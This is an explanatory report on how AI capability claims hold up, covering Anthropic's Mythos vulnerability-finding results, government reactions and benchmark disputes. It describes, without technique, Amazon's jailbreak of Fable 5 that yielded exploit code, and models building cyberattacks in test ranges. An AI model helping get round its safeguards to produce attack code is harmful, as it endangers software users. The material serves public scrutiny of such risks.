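Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compared the first number with the last. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he called the result "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September. He told a trade magazine that "the evidence still doesn't match the launch narrative" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

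The comparison is too harsh. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087, of which they had patched 629, or 12%. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the review against the dashboard and noticed that VulnCheck had used the lower count of fixes. The choice of count also affects the trend. Garrity's own September article, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), gives the dashboard's figure at that time as 421, so by that measure maintainers patched another 208 flaws in two months, not 15.

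Cornelißen also points out that neither count includes repairs that partners made to their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the 217 fixes in the entire ledger. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its products at the end of its article. He runs a small AI flaw-finding project himself.

The slow repairs are still a problem for Project Glasswing, whose purpose was to repair software before attackers had similar models. In May, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In October it launched a scanning service that projects can join, and wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The number of repairs mainly reflects how fast people can check and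 fix code, so it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. Anthropic told the maintainers about the flaws before it told the public, so the low number could equally mean that flaws were repaired before attackers could use them.

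### Real flaws, but less serious ones

Anthropic was more accurate about whether the flaws were real than about how serious they were. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's findings and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. They wrote that if that rate held, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws to report.

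The rate was lower in later checks. By Anthropic's May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real flaws, but only 62% to be high or critical. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model had put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

The share of flaws found to be real also depends on who reviews them. Anthropic's latest figure, 94.2%, comes from security firms it engaged and covers only the findings they reviewed. It includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic explains these rules on its dashboard, but an official who saw only the percentage could easily conclude that 94% of the reports were useful.

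In November the scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the team accepted only five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and found that one had the problem backwards. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. His team had recently raised its own threshold for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic does not seem to say which model the service uses, so this was not a direct test of Mythos Preview.

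### Why informed people disagreed

Some of the disagreement arose because people were discussing different versions of the model. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that partners received on 7 April. Several of the first outside tests used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so critics who said the two models were level were right about that version. AISI's first report also covered only the early version, so an official who read it in April and missed the May update would have underestimated the model that partners were using.

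Saturated benchmarks also hid the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's six longest short-form tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and succeeded on the sixth when AISI removed a limit on computing. Tests like these can show that both models are very capable, but not which is better. The gap appeared only on harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench.

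The most confusion came from mixing up two abilities, finding flaws and building attacks that use them. The curl scan tested only whether the model could find flaws, and the Firefox experiment tested only whether it could build attacks on known ones. People could reasonably think that Anthropic was exaggerating if they had read about curl, or be alarmed if they had read about Firefox.

Some of the sceptics' arguments have held up better than others. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected in April that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no proper comparison with existing tools. Both objections were fair. Anthropic has since published a rate, with the limits described above, but there is still no good public comparison of how well different tools find flaws on the same budget.

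In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous. But he noted that maintainers had patched almost none of them, and he saw "something fishy about the data". The dashboard shows that repairs have remained slow. In September Garrity found that two of Anthropic's lists were inconsistent, with 70 catalogued flaws in one and 82 in the other, and wondered whether AI had helped to compile them without enough review.

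AISI's ranges and Epoch AI's index both show a large advance in the ability to build attacks, which was the main reason for the alarm about Claude Mythos Preview. These results contradict Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who dismissed the alarm as self-delusion.

Marcus argued that the threat was less immediate than the public had been led to believe. The evidence so far partly supports him. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get past a competent defence. But Epoch AI expects that if such models become widely available, companies will have to patch their software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges, which should provide better evidence than either side had in April.

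## How did governments respond to the Mythos announcement?

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview helped move the Trump administration from opposing AI safety rules to ordering a voluntary testing scheme for new models. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models so tightly that the company took them offline worldwide.

The administration had at first been far from taking either step. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden under which developers shared safety test results with the government. A month later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes both events and presents Mythos Preview as the reason officials changed their minds.

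| Date in 2026 | What officials did | Main information behind it | Outside test public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 31 March | Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question chief executives | Unclear, perhaps a private briefing on Mythos Preview | No |
| 7 April | Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair warn bank heads | Anthropic's account | No |
| 17 April | The White House chief of staff meets Amodei | Anthropic's account and AISI's tests | Yes |
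| 21 May | Trump calls off an executive order | Objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser | Yes |
| 2 June | Trump signs a softer version | The same evidence, and a compromise on timing | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Not of the reported bypass |
| 26–30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions | Talks with Anthropic and a new safeguard | Not of the reported bypass |

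### From private briefings to the White House

*Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent held a call with technology executives a week before the launch. They asked Amodei, Altman and the heads of Google, Microsoft and two security companies how secure AI models were and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* dates the call to April, adds Elon Musk to the participants, and reports that Mythos Preview prompted it. If Mythos prompted the call and the call came before the launch, officials were already acting on private information.

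An unnamed Anthropic official quoted in the Miami Herald said the company had briefed senior people across the US government before the launch, including staff at CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). No public record shows how Anthropic described the model in those meetings or which caveats it gave.

On launch day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos Preview and similar models. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems, though one flaw could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank through the browser. Officials were extrapolating from general software to finance, which was reasonable because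 banks use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Canada's finance ministry and central bank held a similar meeting three days later.

Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, told Fox News that week that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had announced the limited release as its own plan, so the public had two accounts of who made the decision.

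AISI's tests, in which the model took over a simulated company network, were public by 14 April, when *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed them. When Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei on 17 April, officials could already compare Anthropic's account with an outside one.

Bessent joined that meeting, which took place during a court case. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the Treasury and other agencies still wanted access to Mythos Preview. The hacking ability that alarmed officials also made them want the model, and one official complained that Anthropic was successfully using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

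Sacks, an investor who had left his White House post in March, had often accused Anthropic of fearmongering. But *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Mythos warning was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at coding, they also get better at finding bugs and combining them into attacks. That argument doesn't rely on Anthropic's figures. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said that week that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months.

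### An order that took two attempts

By early May the administration was discussing several kinds of testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May to give CAISI early access to their models. The next day Hassett said the White House was studying an order that would require future models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before their public release, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

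The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was much weaker than the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested. The FDA can keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, but the order contained no such power. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft under which developers could choose to give the government access to a model before release, with a 90-day review window.

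The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks had called him that morning, reportedly to pass on an industry worry that voluntary review would become mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention "a few last-minute calls", but they name only Sacks as a caller and do not report a call from any rival developer.

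Other people close to Trump wanted the government to do more. A few days earlier, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked Trump for compulsory testing. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent had complained privately that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was responding too slowly to Mythos Preview.

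Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Sacks had dropped his opposition after the review window shrank from 90 days to 30, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never mentions Anthropic or its models. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks, and directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse could help with the slow repairs that have held back Project Glasswing.

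Section 3 of the order, which deals with new models, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government's access would therefore come before even a limited release like that of Mythos Preview.

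The same section states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. A later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce soon used one of them.

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and gave the public Fable 5, which had much stronger ones. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody had objected.

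Officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic over who was using the earlier model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

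Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and told Bessent the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run its tests.

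At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He made no exception for allies, foreigners living in the United States or Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

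Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce had also held for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export.

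The two sides described the jailbreak very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

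Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports, as the first statement did not, that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that all the models it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

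This is the right comparison, because a jailbreak adds danger only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She read it and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the government's letter when he testified to a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that assesses models and said Commerce had not needed other departments to sign off. It is unclear from his answers whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out.

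### How the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not describe them, and he reserved the right to change his mind, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the list had about 100 organisations and that the NSA had been among the users affected by the controls. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risks, and both models were available again the next day.

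By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also said CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's account of their view. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, the filter removed little danger, and the government gained more from the promises than from the filter.

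The directive also affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this should not become the norm. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. The scheme was still legally voluntary, but declining to take part had begun to look risky.

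### Britain tested while the EU negotiated

The British government could check Anthropic's claims within a week of the launch because AISI had the staff, the test networks and access to the model. AISI does not say when its access began, so it may have started testing before the launch.

Ministers used the results immediately. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026) warned business leaders that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. According to Rowe's *Ministers on AI threats*, they wrote that AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at attacks than any model it had tested before. The following week, the communications regulator Ofcom told operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable", although it also called this "a clear escalation". Both were describing the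 same tests. AISI itself had called the model a "step up" when hacking performance was already improving rapidly, which gives some support to each wording. The independent assessment gave British officials better evidence, but they still had to choose how to describe it.

AISI recommended security updates, access controls and good logging. Those precautions are worth taking whichever description is more accurate.

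The EU had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. The Next Web reported that four or five meetings between the company and the European Commission made little progress. Anthropic also turned down an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and could use them to obtain access, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

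Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), and that weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on security and, as Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, on how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems. Lutnick banned foreign users during these talks. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

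On 10 September, five months after the launch, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA still lacked the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Until ENISA gained access, European officials who wanted to judge the model had to rely on Anthropic, its partners and the published work of outside testers such as AISI.

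### How much did Mythos Preview cause?

The case that a developer's announcement influenced officials is stronger here than for AlphaGo or DeepSeek. Officials met specifically about the model within hours of its launch, and Hassett described Anthropic's restraint as part of the government's response. The administration had dismissed AI safety for more than a year, but it drafted a testing scheme within weeks. Anthropic also says it worked with the government on the approach behind the June order.

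But the government may already have been planning some kind of testing. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that a framework was "fairly far along" and that, according to one of its two sources, officials had begun it before the release of Mythos Preview. That framework was narrower, covering Pentagon tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. Officials could still have begun it after Anthropic's private briefings, which came before the release, so the model might have prompted this framework too. Knowing when they began would help settle this.

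Because of the private briefings, officials may have heard Anthropic's account weeks before the public did. The briefings therefore weaken the claim that the public announcement changed policy, but not the claim that Anthropic's account did. Anthropic's influence is harder to isolate in the period after AISI published its results, because those results alone could have persuaded an official.

Mythos Preview is probably why the administration wrote an order in the spring of 2026 and why the order is mostly about hacking. But it does not explain the order's terms, because Sacks and others who feared licensing got the review window cut by two-thirds although there was no new evidence about what the model could do.

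### A warning that turned on its author

Anthropic had told officials that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. It then released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. An official who believed the original warning had good reason to be alarmed by any hole in those safeguards. Anthropic had an afternoon to convince such officials that this particular hole did not lead to the dangerous abilities.

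Comments by an administration official fit this explanation. The official told Axios that other models were not national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. AISI's tests gave this distinction some support, since the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed an attack that GPT-5.5 could not. But the tests provide little evidence about Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

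Hostility towards Anthropic could also explain why the government singled it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had tried to exclude the company from military work, publicly celebrated the restrictions. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

LeCun blamed the directive on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering." Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for government power to block releases, but only with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Lutnick blocked the models without publishing an assessment, so Anthropic was subjected to the power it had requested without the safeguards. Other developers could conclude that it is unwise to warn officials about their own models, which would leave officials less informed.

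### Trump's own statements

Trump sounded less alarmed than Bessent. When he called off the order in May, he told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Frazier and Rozenshtein quote an unnamed source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

In the order he signed twelve days later, he acknowledged that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". But he also credited America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". That line, already in the leaked draft, reflected the same concern that had stopped the first version.

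## How do other capability claims fare when outsiders check them?

Outsiders have found some of developers' capability claims exaggerated, some accurate, and some accurate only under a particular test setup. The best-documented cases can't show how often developers exaggerate, because people write about embarrassments and triumphs far more often than about routine scores that hold up. The cases are more useful for showing which kinds of evidence have proved reliable.

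### Exaggerated claims

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video of what looked like a live conversation. A person draws a duck, shuffles cups and silently makes the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors, while a voice comments on each action almost immediately. But Google confirmed to Bloomberg that its staff had shown Gemini still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. For rock, paper, scissors, they had given the model all three hand signs together, with a hint that this was a game.

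Google published that prompt in a blog post for developers on launch day, but in the note under the video it mentioned only that it had shortened the delays and answers. Gemini did recognise the game, but the video exaggerated how fast it worked and how little help it needed, which is what most viewers would have remembered. By mid-2025 Google offered a phone assistant that could talk about what the camera showed, so the video gave a fair idea of what came later, though not of what Gemini could do in 2023.

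In December 2024, OpenAI said that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it did worse than OpenAI had stated. The new score was about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

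Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Epoch AI used 290 problems, so a score of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points at 95% confidence. But OpenAI seems to have used an older set of 180 problems and much more computing power. It also tested a different model. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the public o3 was "a different model" tuned for use in products, and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested.

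OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which roughly matched Epoch AI's result. Its 25% figure was therefore genuine, but it described a system that no customer could use. ARC Prize found a similar drop on its own reasoning tests, and The Decoder concluded in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* that results from unreleased models should be treated with caution.

FrontierMath was less independent of OpenAI than it looked. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and that Epoch AI had not communicated this clearly enough. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he could not vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch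 AI had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen.

FrontierMath is no longer a good test of AI's limits. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. An official who remembered only that o3's score had fallen from 25% to 10% would have badly underestimated the models that came less than two years later.

A developer can also mislead by choosing which scores to publish. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry statistical method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

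*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, its main model of 2025. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered their own private versions on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical versions.

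Some of that gain can be legitimate. If ten versions really differ, the best one is a better model, and a developer does nothing wrong by releasing it. The gain is entirely luck only when the versions are the same. Publishing one version's score and releasing another is harder to defend. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, writes that Meta denied doing this with Llama 4, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

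The mistake about the Erdős problems started with the ambiguous word "open". The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing questions posed by Paul Erdős, many of them unsolved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

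Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported that Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and an accurate account of it would have been good publicity. The qualification was lost from one post to the next, much as qualifications were lost between witnesses and senators in Congress.

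AI soon produced original mathematics, which some readers may have concluded it could not do. In January 2026 a user obtained a proof of Erdős problem 728 by combining OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic. Much bigger results followed within the year.

### Claims that held up

DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, faced an unusually fair test in a contest called CASP. Since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not yet published. They give the teams only each protein's sequence of amino acids, its chemical building blocks. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured shapes without knowing who made them.

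In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. The score reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Even in the hardest category, its median was 87. DeepMind called AlphaFold a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge. That was accurate for the contest's task of predicting the final shape of single proteins. The result showed little about how proteins fold, how they move, or how quickly the predictions would lead to new medicines, the benefit that interested the public. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

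Mathematicians had known for decades or longer about the problems that AI solved in 2026, which were not set by a contest organiser. In July OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that dates from the 1970s. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists two more results. One is OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. The other is a proof by Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

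A published proof contains all the evidence readers need to check it, but to interpret a benchmark score they also need to know which attempts the developer left out, how much computing it used and whether the model had seen the questions before. None of this affects whether a proof is valid, even if the model failed a thousand times before finding it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Experts may need months to check a long proof, and they sometimes miss errors. Proof assistants, such as the program Lean, can do this work instead. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails.

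Readers therefore do not have to trust the developer, the AI model, or even their own understanding of the argument. They can download the file and run the check, often on an ordinary computer. They still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to have examined closely, and make sure the author has not added the conclusion as an assumption. Somebody also has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one people care about. That can be difficult when the original question was vague, but reading one statement is far easier than reading hundreds of pages of argument.

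A machine-checked proof shows only that the theorem is true. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get nine hours for all six. DeepMind disclosed both facts, which readers could not have learned from the proofs.

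Lean would not have caught the Erdős mistake either, because a formal proof of an already published theorem would pass the check as easily as a proof of a new one. Weil's error was about who had solved the problems first, and only someone who knew the literature could correct it.

Nobody can formally prove most of the claims that matter to officials, such as that a model will save a health service money or that it cannot help a terrorist. But mathematical results are useful evidence about general reasoning ability, and once a result has been checked, an official can accept it immediately, however much the developer stands to gain from it.

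### Scores that depend on the test setup

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. Faisal reports both figures from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Both are true because they measure the model's performance under different setups.

As with the first GPT-6 Astra, the standard setup compares models on equal terms, while the adapted setup adds memory features that the developer designed. The 100% score is more useful to a customer who will use those features, but the 70.3% is a better starting point for an official who wants to know which company is ahead or how much models have improved since last year.

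OpenAI's experiments on the older GPT-5.6 Sol show how much memory affects the score. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

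The choice of setup can also change which model comes first.

| Model | Standard setup | Score in ARC Prize's main results table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores in the last column come from ARC Prize, which does not name the setup in its table. The scores for Astra and Gemini match the adapted scores that Faisal gives, so Claude's is presumably an adapted score too. Anthropic and OpenAI could each truthfully claim to have the leading model, Anthropic on the standard setup and OpenAI on the adapted one.

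The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but the first score comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup, OpenAI's models rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an enormous gain. Many outlets exaggerated it by comparing the two scores in the table directly, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did so too.

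Outsiders can also raise a score in this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it cleared every level when it used a setup built by the chip maker Nvidia.

Outside testers can make a model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that the software around a model has a huge effect on the results of AI agent tests, especially for weaker models. It also reports that faults in the online services testers use to access models cause more errors than anything else, and that new models are affected most. Errors are therefore most likely just after a launch, when officials most want an independent figure. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own setup for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and models' scores rose significantly. Before the upgrade, anyone comparing its scores with developers' higher ones might have accused the developers of exaggerating.

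### Figures that changed after the launch

Test setups also help explain why the numbers in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed. Forlini compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI itself had changed five measures within hours of publishing it on 3 September 2026.

| Figure in the post | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
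| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking benchmark | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a lower rate is better. OpenAI told Forlini that most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the setup and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. Variation of that size could explain most of the changes, but not easily a drop of almost ten points in a competitor's score. Some changes did not favour Astra. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, and the higher hacking score made OpenAI's older model look closer to the new one.

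Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the revised score, because versions and settings often change in the last days before a launch. He would like developers to say what changed whenever they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious and pointed out that companies can rerun a test under different conditions until the result improves. They also noticed that OpenAI's system card does not say how many questions the hallucination test contained. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is due to chance. It easily could be with 100 questions, but probably not with 1,000.

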